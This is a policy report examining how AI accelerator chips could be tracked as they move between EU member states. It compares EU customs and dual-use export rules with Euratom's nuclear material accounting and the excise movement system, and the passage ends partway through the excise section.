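# Tracking AI chip transfers within the EU single market

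## Why a chip can cross an EU border without a customs record

The European Union is a customs union, so its 27 member states share one external border for goods and run no customs checks between themselves. A processor that enters through a Dutch port can reach a data centre in Poland a few days later without customs officers in either country recording the journey. The lack of a record matters more for AI accelerators than for most goods, because some governments restrict who may have them and some people want to count them.

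A registry could fill the gap by recording which accelerators exist, who holds them and where, and updating the record at each transfer. For the EU, such a registry is only an idea. The closest working model comes from nuclear energy, where European authorities have for decades kept records of uranium and plutonium as they move between member states across the same open borders.

### Accelerators and how they are sold

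An accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI training and use. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to speed up 3D graphics. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note from the European Union to the OECD's competition committee, lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the makers and describes two routes to the customer. Either an equipment manufacturer builds the chips into its own hardware, or the chip maker sells directly to data centres and large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

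The smallest unit on sale is usually a card that fits into an ordinary server. Large buyers more often take a complete server with eight accelerators or a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72. A full rack weighs more than a tonne, but a technician can take a server apart, and a single card fits in a rucksack. Records that count only servers will therefore miss any chips removed from them.

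The EU note counts 19 announced AI Factories in 16 member states, which are publicly backed supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced processors each. It also describes five planned AI Gigafactories with at least 100,000 processors each, at an estimated total cost of EUR 20 billion. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) would expand the role of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, to include these. The processor figures are planned sizes, not counts of installed chips. JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, which is already running, has roughly 24,000 accelerators. Private cloud companies hold more, but seldom publish figures for a single site.

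At eight chips per server, a site with 25,000 accelerators has about 3,100 servers, and a Gigafactory has 12,500 or more. Those are ordinary quantities for a warehouse to manage, so counting the chips at a known large site is unlikely to be the difficult part of running a registry. Finding out which sites to count and what happened to the chips on the way there looks harder.

### One declaration, then free circulation

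When goods arrive from outside the EU, the importer or its agent files an import declaration with the customs authority of one member state. Once the importer has settled any duty and the authority has released the goods, the goods are in free circulation. They then have the same customs status as goods made in the EU, and their owner may move them to any other member state without further customs formalities.

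The import declaration holds a tariff code, a value, the importer's identity, the country of origin, and a weight or quantity. It has no standard field for serial numbers, and nobody updates it when the goods move on. Servers and laptops generally fall under the same tariff heading, 8471, which covers automatic data-processing machines. To find AI servers in old declarations, an official would have to rely on the free-text description and the price, which for an eight-chip server is high enough to be a useful clue. These machines carry no duty, so customs has little revenue reason to describe them more closely.

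Suppose a Dutch distributor clears 100 eight-chip servers through customs at Rotterdam. Dutch customs records the 100 machines, but not the 800 accelerators inside them. The distributor sends 60 servers by lorry to a data centre near Warsaw and keeps the rest in a warehouse. Six months later, the Polish operator sells ten of its servers to a Czech company. There are now 400 accelerators in Poland, 320 in the Netherlands and 80 in Czechia, but the Dutch record has not changed, and Polish and Czech customs have no record of the machines. The sales do leave traces in invoices, transport papers, VAT returns and trade statistics. But the tax and statistical returns give only totals by value, so nobody could use them to follow a particular machine.

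EU customs law would also have let the distributor move the chips to Poland under a transit procedure and clear them there, in which case the import declaration would be in Poland. Which country records the import therefore depends partly on the importer's convenience. If tariff codes were finer, subtracting declared exports from declared imports might give a rough total for the EU as a whole. The same calculation for each member state would be misleading, most of all for countries with big ports.

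### What export-control law requires inside the EU

Export-control law is another possible source of records. The EU's main instrument, the Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A firm needs an authorisation to export anything on the regulation's general list, Annex I, from the EU, but usually does not need one to send the same item to another member state.

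Article 11 makes an exception for a much shorter list, Annex IV. A firm needs an authorisation to transfer those items even within the EU, and must apply for it in the member state the item leaves. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, gives stealth technology and strategic control as examples. Nuclear items are another large part of the list. The Austrian economy ministry (BMWET) explains in *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items* that most nuclear-related items are on the list and that applicants generally have to supply a technical classification and a signed end-use certificate.

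Some nuclear material has been exempt from that requirement. The *Annex IV List referred to in Article 22(1) of this Regulation* (2017), part of the predecessor regulation, includes the nuclear category with exceptions, one of which is entry 0C001, covering natural uranium. Natural uranium could therefore move between member states without a dual-use transfer licence, though its holders still had to account for it to Euratom. A chip registry could likewise record transfers without requiring a licence for them.

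Before November 2025, the Annex I entry most likely to cover accelerators was 4A003, for digital computers whose "Adjusted Peak Performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion floating-point calculations a second). The measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each processor's peak 64-bit rate is multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and the results are added up across processors that share memory. A server with eight vector accelerators, each able to do 10 trillion such calculations a second, scores 8 × 0.9 × 10 = 72, just over the threshold. A server with eight chips that work only on the 16-bit and 8-bit numbers common in AI scores zero, however quickly it trains a model. The old entry could therefore cover an AI server, but only because of its 64-bit performance, which matters more for scientific simulation than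 for AI.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) changed that by replacing Annex I. It came out on 14 November 2025 and took effect the next day. The Commission traced part of the new list to commitments that all member states had accepted by May 2025. The new entries in the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) include 3A501.a.16, described only as "integrated circuits", and 4A507, which covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one of those circuits. The second entry therefore covers any card, server or rack that contains a chip meeting the first.

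The technical parameters in 3A501.a.16 decide which accelerators count, so a seller has to check model by model. Outside commentary suggests that the entry covers AI hardware but does not settle the question. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) and the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* both describe a group of advanced computing circuits, but their shared example is the field-programmable logic device, a chip that its buyer configures after purchase, not a GPU. Hamamoto's *EU 500-Series Controls Explained* does connect the new entries with advanced AI, but it is a company column and carries less weight. On balance, the EU has probably had an entry that covers top-end data-centre accelerators since 15 November 2025, though older and smaller models may well fall outside it.

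Annex IV lists the items that need an authorisation to move between member states. The 2025 regulation replaced only Annex I. Baker McKenzie noted that some of the changes affect Annex IV, because Article 17 requires the Commission to amend that annex when a change to Annex I concerns an item on both lists. But an entry that was new in 2025 had no counterpart in Annex IV to update. So accelerators very probably remain outside Annex IV, and the Dutch distributor needs no EU authorisation to send its servers to Warsaw.

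Under Article 11(9), the seller must still state clearly in the commercial documents for an intra-EU transfer of any Annex I item that the item is subject to controls if someone exports it from the EU. These documents include sales contracts, order confirmations, invoices and dispatch notes. The notice warns the Polish buyer, but the rule does not require the seller to send a copy to any authority, so the record stays in the two companies' files.

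Member states may ask for more in a few situations:

- Under Article 11(2) a state may require an authorisation for other listed items if the seller or the authority knows that their final destination is outside the EU. A direct export there would also have to need an individual authorisation, and nobody may be due to process the items in the receiving state. The target is the detour, in which a firm sends goods to a neighbour only to ship them on.
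- Under Article 11(8) a state may require firms to supply additional information on intra-EU transfers of items in Category 5, Part 2, which covers information security, chiefly encryption products.

The first power depends on somebody knowing the final destination, which is information a registry would be meant to provide. The second is a better precedent because it lets a government collect information on transfers of listed goods without licensing them, much as a chip registry would. It does not cover Categories 3 and 4, which list chips and computers, so a registry could not be based on it without new law.

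Article 11(6) suggests a limit on that law, whatever its form, because it bars states from enforcing the authorisation rules through controls at internal frontiers. They may use only the normal procedures that they apply throughout the customs territory. A registry would presumably have to work the same way, using reports from firms and site visits. National practice would also vary. In Belgium the regions legislate, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites a Flemish decree of December 2025 and a Walloon decree of 2014, both of which regulate transfers as well as exports.

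The regulation does require a firm to disclose where goods are inside the EU when it applies for an individual export authorisation, except for certain favoured destinations. The firm must state whether the items are or will be in a member state other than the one receiving the application. If so, that other state's authority has ten working days to object, and an objection binds the state that received the application. This helps with honest exporters but not with smugglers, who do not apply for authorisation.

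### Reasons to follow chips, and objections

Smuggling is the most immediate reason to track chips within the EU. An accelerator that moves through two or three member states and then leaves the EU under a false description is hard to trace back, since the only customs record of it is in the country where it first arrived. Supplier countries also have their own reasons to follow these movements. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, a US rule of January 2025, which Washington abandoned a few months later, included the Netherlands on a list of eligible destinations but not Poland. Some buyers had to promise not to transfer chips to destinations off the list. Such a buyer would have broken that promise by sending chips by lorry from Rotterdam to Warsaw, even though the trip would not have created a customs record.

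Tracking chips could also help governments verify an agreement to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, if they ever made one. Each government would want evidence that the others were complying, and large stocks of accelerators are among the few physical things an inspector could count. Tracking could also support public oversight. Governments are spending heavily on AI computing, and a legislator might reasonably ask how much of it there is and who controls it.

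There are serious objections to a central registry of AI chips. Competitors could work out from a company's stock of accelerators how large a model it could train and when. A list of where Europe's most valuable hardware is kept would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services, so the registry would need guarding. Defence ministries would want exemptions, and chips could go unrecorded under each one. Some people object on principle to a state tracking general-purpose equipment that most owners use for harmless work, and to any new formality inside a market created to remove them. Cost seems to me the weakest objection for large sites, since an operator with thousands of accelerators already has to keep an asset list for insurance and repairs. It is a fair complaint for a small firm with two cards in a workstation, and a minimum size for reporting would be the obvious answer.

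The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026 to replace the 2023 semiconductor law, already makes allowances for commercial secrecy. It includes a platform on which companies could share supply-chain information, but only in aggregated form and only if it is not commercially sensitive. After a supply alert, the Commission could request information from individual companies, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, but companies that had joined the platform would not have to reply. The legislative tracker BILL also lists supply-chain mapping and, for crises, priority orders and common purchasing.

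The Commission's proposal is meant to anticipate shortages, because the Commission worries that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. The Commission is not trying to find out where chips go after delivery, and aggregated figures could not show that. The proposal is still the closest thing in EU policy to a registry, and its exemption for companies on the platform fairly indicates how much disclosure the Commission thought industry would accept. As of December 2026, the EU does not appear to have a registry of individual accelerators or a formal proposal for one, though an internal or national list could exist without much publicity.

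### Counting what should be there

A registry would need a way to tell whether its records are true. Accountants and nuclear inspectors use the same method. They begin with a physical inventory, which is what people find when they count or measure the stock. They then add every recorded arrival and subtract every recorded departure or loss, and the result at any later date is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At the next count they compare the two:

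unaccounted difference = physical inventory − book inventory

Suppose the data centre near Warsaw counts 8,000 accelerators on 1 January. During the year it records the arrival of 480 from Rotterdam, the sale of 80 to the Czech company and the scrapping of 12 that failed. Its book inventory on 31 December is 8,000 + 480 − 80 − 12 = 8,388. If staff then count 8,380, the unaccounted difference is −8. The missing accelerators might be in a stolen server, or in one sent for repair without a record. The difference doesn't identify the cause, but it gives an inspector a place to start. Small differences are normal with uranium powder or plutonium in solution because every measurement has some error. Accelerators are counted in whole units, so the expected difference is zero and any other result needs an explanation.

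The method cannot detect a delivery if the data centre never records it and hides the machines during the count, because both figures are then wrong by the same amount and the difference is still zero. Checking the sender's records would reveal the delivery, provided that the sender had reported the shipment.

Two organisations apply these ideas to nuclear material in Europe. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has the same member states as the EU. The European Commission runs its safeguards, using records and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in the uses its holders have declared. Plant operators report their stocks and movements directly to the Commission. Euratom calls the unaccounted difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a worldwide body linked to the United Nations, verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful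 use. It addresses its findings to states because governments promised not to build weapons.

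## How Euratom records nuclear material moving between member states

The European Commission runs Euratom's safeguards under Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty, and under Article 79 it must require records from those who produce, use or transport nuclear material. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), Euratom has exclusive competence in this field, and the Commission has set the detailed duties by regulation since 1959.

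The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). They replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025, but operators will keep using most of the old forms until October 2028. An operator is anyone who runs, or plans to run, an installation for nuclear material, such as a fuel factory, a power station or a university laboratory. If a company outside the EU controls the installation, the installation's local management has the operator's duties.

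Operators send their accounts electronically and directly to the Commission, except in one scheme for very small holders, where the figures go through a government first. The treaty also requires operators to notify their national authority of what they report. A German factory that ships fuel and a Spanish power station that receives it therefore report to the same office on the same form. If 27 national authorities each kept a chip registry instead, they would have to exchange and reconcile their records before anyone could trace a shipment from Rotterdam to Warsaw.

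### The monthly report

The operator of a new installation must describe it to the Commission at least 200 days before the first consignment arrives. The description covers the layout, the kinds of material, the routes they will follow through the buildings and the method of counting them. After consulting the operator and the member state, the Commission divides the installation into material balance areas and gives each a four-character code. In each area the operator must be able to determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out, and to count the stock when necessary. A large plant may have several areas, and moving a sample from a workshop in one to a laboratory in another counts as a shipment.

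From the day it first holds nuclear material, the operator sends a monthly inventory change report for each area, within 15 days of the end of the month. The report lists every change that occurred or was discovered during the month. If nothing changed, the operator still sends a report and carries over the previous month's book inventory. It numbers its reports, and the lines in each report, in sequence without gaps. The Commission can therefore tell a month without changes from a missing report.

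Each line also has a checksum, a number calculated from the other entries, so that the Commission's software can spot lines garbled in transmission. *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), the European Commission's guidelines for operators, includes the method of calculation. The checksum does not protect against an operator that falsifies its own figures, because anybody can calculate a valid one.

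A two-letter code on each line gives the type of change. These are the codes that matter most for a transfer, and for the checks that follow it:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SD | Shipment to another material balance area in the EU |
| RD | Receipt from another material balance area in the EU |
| SF | Export to a third country |
| RF | Import from a third country |
| SN | Transfer to an activity outside Euratom safeguards, such as defence use in France |
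| DI | Difference between the shipper's and the receiver's measurement |
| LA | Accidental loss |
| MF | Adjustment of the books after a physical count |

The European Commission's 2005 guidelines define SD and RD as domestic shipment and domestic receipt, and SF and RF as their foreign equivalents. "Domestic" means anywhere in the EU, so a consignment from Hamburg to Munich, one from Hamburg to Madrid, and a move between two areas of a single plant all have the same code. To find only the transfers that crossed a national border, an official has to look up where the shipping and receiving areas are. Euratom needs no separate procedure for transfers between member states because it records every move between areas, whether or not it crosses a border.

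France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, can keep material and plants assigned to defence outside the regulation. When civil material moves to defence use, the operator records the quantity under the code SN, so the Commission knows how much has left the system but not what happens to it afterwards.

### Forty fuel assemblies from Germany to Spain

A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium pellets, which reactor staff handle as a single piece. Suppose a German factory sells 40 of them to a Spanish power station. Each contains 500 kg of uranium enriched to 4% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%. The lorries leave on 30 March and arrive on 2 April.

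The regulation's unit of record is the batch, a portion of material that the operator treats as one for accounting purposes. If the factory makes each assembly its own batch, it adds 40 lines to its March report, and the power station adds 40 to its April report. With invented area codes and batch names, the entries for the first assembly would look like this:

| Field | German factory, March report | Spanish station, April report |
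|---|---|---|
| Reporting area | DE01 | ES01 |
| Type of change | SD | RD |
| Other area | ES01 (receiver) | DE01 (shipper) |
| Batch | FA-0001 | FA-0001 |
| Number of items | 1 | 1 |
| Category | Low-enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Uranium | 500,000 g | 500,000 g |
| Uranium-235 | 20,000 g | 20,000 g |
| Date of change | 30 March | 2 April |

Each operator names the other's area. The power station must also enter the receipt under the factory's batch name, even if it numbers batches differently, and the factory must give it all the information it needs for the report. If the station prefers its own name, it can later add a line with the code RB, for rebatching, that gives the old and new names. An operator may not reuse a batch name for a different batch in the same area. Two factories could still both choose FA-0001, so an official needs both the shipping area and the batch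 name to be certain which assembly a line refers to.

The March shipment is due in the Commission's files by 15 April and the April receipt by 15 May. Suppose that the German area held 100 assemblies at the start of March and the Spanish area 60, that nothing else moves, and that both operators report on the last permitted day. The Commission's copy of the books then changes as follows:

| Latest reports in the Commission's files | German area | Spanish area | Shipped but not yet received |
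|---|---|---|---|
| February (until 15 April) | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| March (15 April to 15 May) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| April (from 15 May) | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The assemblies travel for three days, but the Commission's records show them in transit for a month. On 10 April all 40 are in Spain, while the latest reports still list them in Germany. The Commission learns of the departure up to 16 days after it happens and of the arrival up to 43 days after, though operators may report earlier. These delays may be tolerable for material that emits radiation and needs a special container. They result from monthly reporting, so better software at the Commission would not shorten them.

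A loss on the road would not appear in either operator's own balance. If the factory and the power station both counted their stock on 31 March while 40 assemblies were on a motorway in France, each would find 60 assemblies against a book inventory of 60, so the unaccounted difference would be zero in both areas. Only someone who compared the two reports would see that 40 assemblies had left one area and had not yet arrived in the other.

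### Pairing the two reports

The European Commission's guidelines list "transit matching" among the checks that its staff make on operators' reports, along with checks on deadlines, quality and consistency. The fields on the form suggest that, for each SD line, a program can search the receiving area's reports for an RD line with the same batch name and the factory's area code, then compare the number of items, the category of material and the weights. An SD line without a match stays open until the next month's reports. An RD line without a matching SD line is suspicious because someone has reported receiving material that no one has reported sending.

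If no receipt has appeared by 15 May, the Commission can ask either operator for an explanation, and the operator has three weeks to answer unless the two agree on another period. The answer could be due as late as 5 June, 67 days after the lorries left. A shipper that does not know the receiver's area code may enter a single letter instead, F for France or W for any other member state, and add the receiver's full name and address as a comment. A program cannot match such an entry by its codes, so presumably a person does.

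The regulation does not require the Commission to publish how many shipments it fails to match or how long it takes to resolve them. The Commission must evaluate the rules within ten years and report the main findings to the Council, the body of member-state ministers that approved them. The lack of a requirement to publish these figures leaves a gap in the case for copying Euratom, because the number of staff such a system needs depends largely on the share of transfers that go unmatched for innocent reasons. A small office could follow up every case by telephone if one line in a thousand failed to match, but if one in twenty did, investigators would spend most of their time on typing errors.

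### Differences and corrections

The two operators may weigh the same material and get different results. Euratom defines the shipper/receiver difference as the quantity the receiver measures in a batch minus the quantity the shipper stated. It arises mostly with powders, liquids and gases. Suppose a plant ships a cylinder declared to hold 2,000,000 g of uranium and the receiver measures 1,999,400 g. The receiver can enter the shipper's figure under RD, with a measurement code showing that somebody weighed the material in another area, and then add a DI line for −600 g. The two transfer lines still match, and inspectors can add up the DI lines over the years for each pair of sites. Receivers count finished fuel assemblies rather than reweighing the uranium in them, so a consignment of assemblies would normally have no such difference.

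An operator that finds a mistake in a report sends a deletion, marked D, which identifies the wrong line by report number, line number and checksum, and then an addition, marked A, with the right data. It may not overwrite the original line. If it left out a change, it sends a late line, marked L, and names the report that should have included it. The correction has its own date as well as the date of the original entry. In one example from the 2005 guidelines, an operator recorded a shipment of 3,181.792 kg of depleted uranium on 12 November 2003 and corrected it to 3,205.768 kg on 10 December. Both figures stay on file, so an inspector can reconstruct what the operator had reported as of any past date.

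If a shipper corrects a weight that the receiver has already copied, the receiver presumably has to correct its own entry too, or the two entries will no longer match. The regulation requires the shipper to pass on all necessary information, which should cover such corrections, but this depends on the two companies communicating after the goods have arrived and the invoice is settled.

### When a shipment needs advance notice

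For some transfers a report afterwards is not enough, and the operator must warn the Commission first. Articles 23 and 24 require this for trade with third countries and for transfers between France and any other member state, in either direction. Small consignments are exempt, and the threshold is one effective kilogram. This unit counts material by its strategic value as well as its weight, so that a little plutonium scores as much as a great deal of natural uranium. The European Commission defines it as follows:

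- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms;
- for uranium with an enrichment of 1% or more, the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment;
- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, the weight multiplied by 0.0001;
- for uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

Enrichment goes into the formula as a fraction, so 4% is 0.04. The 40 assemblies contain 40 × 500 = 20,000 kg of uranium, and

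20,000 × 0.04² = 20,000 × 0.0016 = 32 effective kilograms.

Squaring the enrichment makes the threshold fall steeply as material gets closer to weapons grade:

| Material | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | about 1.2 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Uranium at 0.5% or below, or thorium | 20,000 kg |

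At 32 effective kilograms, the consignment is far above the threshold, but shipping it to Spain requires no notice under Articles 23 and 24 because neither Germany nor Spain is a nuclear-weapon state. If the German factory sent the same fuel to a French power station, both operators would have to notify the Commission. The factory's notice would have to arrive at least eight working days before packing began. The French operator would have to announce the delivery as early as it could, no later than the day of receipt and at least five working days before unpacking. Both would still use the codes SD and RD in their monthly reports, since France is in the EU, and each would add the reference code of its notice so the Commission could link the documents.

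An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a consignment, because the threshold also applies to everything an installation sends to the same state in any 12 consecutive months. One assembly amounts to 0.8 effective kilograms and would be exempt on its own, but two amount to 1.6 and would not be. Since the wording covers totals that "may exceed" the limit, a factory that expects to send a second assembly should probably give notice of the first. Totals for this rule are by country, whereas those in the monthly report are by material balance area.

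Unlike the monthly report, the notice describes the containers and how an inspector could seal them, the means of transport, the expected dates of departure and arrival, and the intended use of the material. It also gives the place where the material will be ready and the last date on which it can be identified there, so that an inspector can check the assemblies before they go into transport casks. If the country that originally supplied the material has a right to consent to the transfer, the operator has to wait until the Commission confirms that consent.

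France is probably singled out because it has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, while the other 26 member states share one. Material that crosses the French border therefore passes from one agreement to the other, whereas material moving between Germany and Spain stays under the same agreement. The Commission can also require advance notice from a particular installation through the individual terms it sets for each one, so some transfers within the group of 26 may need it too. Nuclear material in waste and ores is exempt from Articles 23 and 24, and other rules apply to shipments of radioactive waste.

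### On the road

Under Article 29, a haulage firm, or a warehouse that stores nuclear material during a journey, may accept or hand over the material only against a signed and dated receipt. The receipt names both parties and states the quantity, category, form and composition. If a full description would help thieves, the parties may replace it with a consignment identifier that can be traced to the shipper's and receiver's records. Carriers do not send monthly reports, but the parties keep the receipts for at least five years. A carrier that already keeps records under national transport rules can use those if they contain the same information.

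Article 31 also requires brokers to keep records, even if they never handle the material. For at least five years after a supply contract ends, they must keep the names of the parties, the date, the quantity and type of material, and its origin and destination. The Commission gets regular information only from the sender and the recipient. Records of what happens in between stay in private files, which investigators can consult when the two accounts differ. This keeps the number of reports down, but a warehouse where goods wait for three weeks has no book inventory, and the Commission may not know the warehouse is involved until it asks.

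The duty to report trouble depends on the kind of transfer. Under Article 25, an operator that has given advance notice must send a special report if it hears that the material is lost or seems to be, or if there has been a considerable delay. It must also report any change to the announced dates. Article 25 does not cover the shipment to Spain, which needs no notice. Article 17 requires any operator to send a special report as soon as it believes that material has been or might have been lost, including during a transfer, but it does not mention delay. If the lorries to Spain stood in a depot for ten days and everyone knew where they were, neither company would have to tell the Commission, but the companies might well have to if the same delay happened on the way to France.

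### The yearly count

At least once every calendar year, and no more than 14 months after the previous count, the operator counts or measures all the nuclear material in each area. It sends the Commission its plan for the count at least 40 days ahead, so inspectors can arrange to attend. Within 30 days of the count, it sends a list of every batch and a material balance report that compares the count with its accounting records. If the count falls mid-month, the operator splits that month's inventory change report in two at the date of the count. The Commission introduced this split in 2005 because the IAEA had been receiving balances without the changes that explained them, and its system kept producing error warnings.

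The European Commission's guidelines give an example in grams of low-enriched uranium. An area begins with 250 g, receives 150 g, ships 125 g and loses 100 g to nuclear reactions, which leaves a book inventory of 175 g. A count of the stock comes to 140 g, so the unaccounted difference is −35 g. The operator enters −35 g under the code MF in its next monthly report, which lowers the books to 140 g, and the next period starts from that figure. At the following count, the books come to 500 g and the stock to 472 g, a difference of −28 g.

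Because the MF entry resets the books each time, the second balance shows only 28 g missing, although 63 g is unaccounted for over the two periods. The earlier entry is still on file, so the Commission can add the two together. It has good reason to do so, because random measurement errors should sometimes go up and sometimes down, and a run of losses may mean a faulty instrument or someone stealing small amounts over time.

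Between counts, inspectors can ask for an up-to-date list of the items in an installation and where they are. For reactors and stores, which hold countable items, the list should match what is physically there under the guidelines. For the processing areas of plants that handle powder or liquid, the list may be based only on the amounts that went in, until the yearly count corrects it. The stricter standard for countable items would suit AI accelerators. Operators must keep their records for as long as the material is on site, and normally for at least five years after it leaves.

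### Small holders

Euratom sets no minimum quantity below which holders are exempt from its rules. The main exemption is for holders of finished products, such as ceramics or alloys, from which the nuclear material cannot in practice be recovered. Everyone else must report, even a school with a few grams of uranium compounds, though small holders file fewer reports.

The Commission groups many holders of small amounts of nuclear material into a single "catch-all" area. To qualify, a holder's stocks of each material, measured as percentages of the limits for those materials, must add up to no more than 100%. The limits are 5 g for plutonium and for highly enriched uranium, 1 kg for low-enriched uranium, 100 kg for natural uranium, 200 kg for thorium and 350 kg for depleted uranium. For example, a holder with 1 g of highly enriched uranium and 20 kg of natural uranium is at 20% + 20% = 40%.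 A holder must notify the Commission immediately if its total passes 100% or a single delivery exceeds one of the limits.

If nothing has changed, a member of the catch-all area sends one report a year, by 31 January, instead of monthly ones. If something has changed, it reports by the 15th of the following month, like everyone else. In 2005 the Commission explained that it had set up the area to reduce visits to small holders, and that the yearly inspection for the IAEA was a check of the accounts at the Commission's own offices. The members' combined material may never exceed one effective kilogram.

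A member state may also set up its own group of small holders, called a national location outside facilities, again with a limit of one effective kilogram. A national authority collects the group's figures and reports them to the Commission, which must still be able to identify each holder's stock. This is the only case in which holders report to the Commission through a government body.

Firms that use uranium for non-nuclear purposes, such as radiation shielding or aircraft counterweights, can apply for a derogation from monthly reporting. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) said its new regulation would reduce the work for users of small amounts, but the regulation may increase the work for some of these firms. Under the 2005 guidelines, a manufacturer of radiography equipment with depleted uranium shielding could combine a year's domestic purchases and sales in one report, and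 did not have to declare equipment returned for maintenance without a change of owner. Article 22 of the new regulation requires a report after any month in which the stock changed. The old rules were easier for the manufacturer, but the Commission could wait up to a year before it could match the firm's shipments with other firms' receipts.

### The 2022 evaluation and the change of forms

The European Commission evaluated Regulation 302/2005 in 2022, using replies from 85 operators and 23 national authorities in 26 member states. According to the Commission's memorandum, the old regulation had largely achieved its aims efficiently, but had gradually become less effective, mainly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed in 17 years. The evaluators recommended matching the amount of reporting more closely to the strategic value of the material, making the rules clearer for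 small holders, the dismantling of old plants and underground waste repositories, and using more digital reporting.

The Commission was judging its own work, and most respondents were already part of the system, so this is modest evidence that the method succeeds. It is better evidence of what participants would accept, because operators bear the cost of monthly reporting and had an opportunity to ask for something else. The Commission kept the monthly cycle and the 15-day deadline, and described the article on inventory change reports as unchanged except for the definition of an operator.

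The Commission's 2023 draft included an article on notifying transfers of items other than nuclear material, such as equipment and technology, where an agreement with a supplier country covers them. The adopted regulation leaves such items out, and the exclusion is explicit in its preamble. Equipment is more like an AI accelerator than uranium is, because it comes in identifiable units and stays useful for years. Had the article remained, Euratom would now be preparing a standard form for tracking equipment transfers.

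The new regulation is already in force, but its annexes, which contain the forms, are taking effect in two stages. The questionnaires for describing an installation, the site description, the yearly programme of activities and the request to exchange supplier obligations have applied since 16 December 2025. The rest apply only from 16 October 2028:

- Annexes III to V, for the inventory change report, the material balance report and the list from the yearly count;
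- Annexes VI and VII, for advance notices;
- Annexes VIII to X, for ore shipments, requests for a derogation and the list of inventory items;
- Annexes XII to XV, for waste.

As of December 2026, operators therefore follow the 2025 articles but fill in the 2005 inventory change report. This makes little difference for a transfer between member states, because the older form already has the codes SD, RD, SF and RF, and fields for the other party's area, the batch, the number of items and the weight. The European Commission lists only two kinds of change to the form: new codes for dismantling, waste repositories and the end of safeguards, and the removal of one code that nobody used properly. The list does not include the rule that the receiver repeats the shipper's batch name, so that rule is very probably older than the 2025 text, where it appears in the new form.

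## How the EU follows other goods across internal borders

EU authorities follow several other kinds of goods between member states without stopping lorries at the border. Tax offices track alcohol, tobacco and fuel, officials can trace individual packets of cigarettes, nuclear regulators approve shipments of radioactive waste, and statistical offices collect monthly figures on almost every kind of goods through a system called Intrastat. The systems for excise goods and radioactive waste require notice before departure, and the tobacco system requires it within a day or so of each movement. Euratom usually learns of a shipment between member states after it has left. Intrastat is slower and much less detailed, but it is the only one of these systems that covers computers.

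### Alcohol, tobacco and fuel

Excise duty is a national tax on alcohol, tobacco and energy products such as petrol. A producer can store these goods untaxed in an authorised warehouse and send them to a warehouse in another member state, where the duty falls due once they go on sale. This arrangement, called duty suspension, attracts fraud because a thief can sell a stolen lorryload of untaxed spirits at a large profit. Member states track the goods through the Excise Movement and Control System (EMCS), which the European Commission says more than 190,000 businesses use.

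Suppose a French distillery sends 20,000 litres of brandy at 40% alcohol to a Polish warehouse. The tanker leaves on 30 March and arrives on 2 April. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2020/262* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. Before departure, the distillery submits a draft electronic document to the French authorities.
2. The French authorities check the data. They also look up both companies in SEED, an EU register of authorised traders and the goods each may handle. If everything is in order, they give the document a unique reference code.
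3. The distillery passes the code to the driver, who must show it to any official who asks during the journey. Meanwhile the French authorities send the document to their Polish counterparts, who forward it to the warehouse.
4. The warehouse submits a report of receipt to the Polish authorities within five working days of the end of the journey, noting any shortage or excess.
5. The Polish authorities check the report and send it to the French authorities, who pass it to the distillery. The report is the proof that the movement has ended.

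Each consignment has its own record. The warehouse replies to a document it already has, so nobody needs to search for a matching receipt. The French authorities should know by about 9 April that the brandy has arrived. Under Euratom's monthly reporting, notice of a receipt on the same date might not reach the Commission until 15 May. A consignment that never arrives stays in the system as an open movement with a known sender, receiver and code. Traders and officials can check its status on an EU website.

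Tax gives the distillery a strong reason to get the movement closed, and to contact a receiver who forgets to report. It has to provide a financial guarantee for the duty, which it recovers after the report of receipt. The EU minimum rate for spirits is EUR 550 per hectolitre (100 litres) of pure alcohol. The tanker holds 20,000 × 0.4 = 8,000 litres, or 80 hectolitres, so the duty is at least 80 × 550 = EUR 44,000. If the brandy disappears and nobody can establish where, the irregularity is legally presumed to have happened in France. The distillery has four months from the date of departure to prove otherwise, or it owes the duty.

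The directive also lets the sender change the destination while the goods are on the road by submitting a new draft. A ship can leave port with fuel that has no buyer yet, as long as the seller names the buyer by the end of the voyage. If the receiver does not report the arrival, the authorities in the destination state can confirm it from other evidence, and the state of dispatch can then close the movement.

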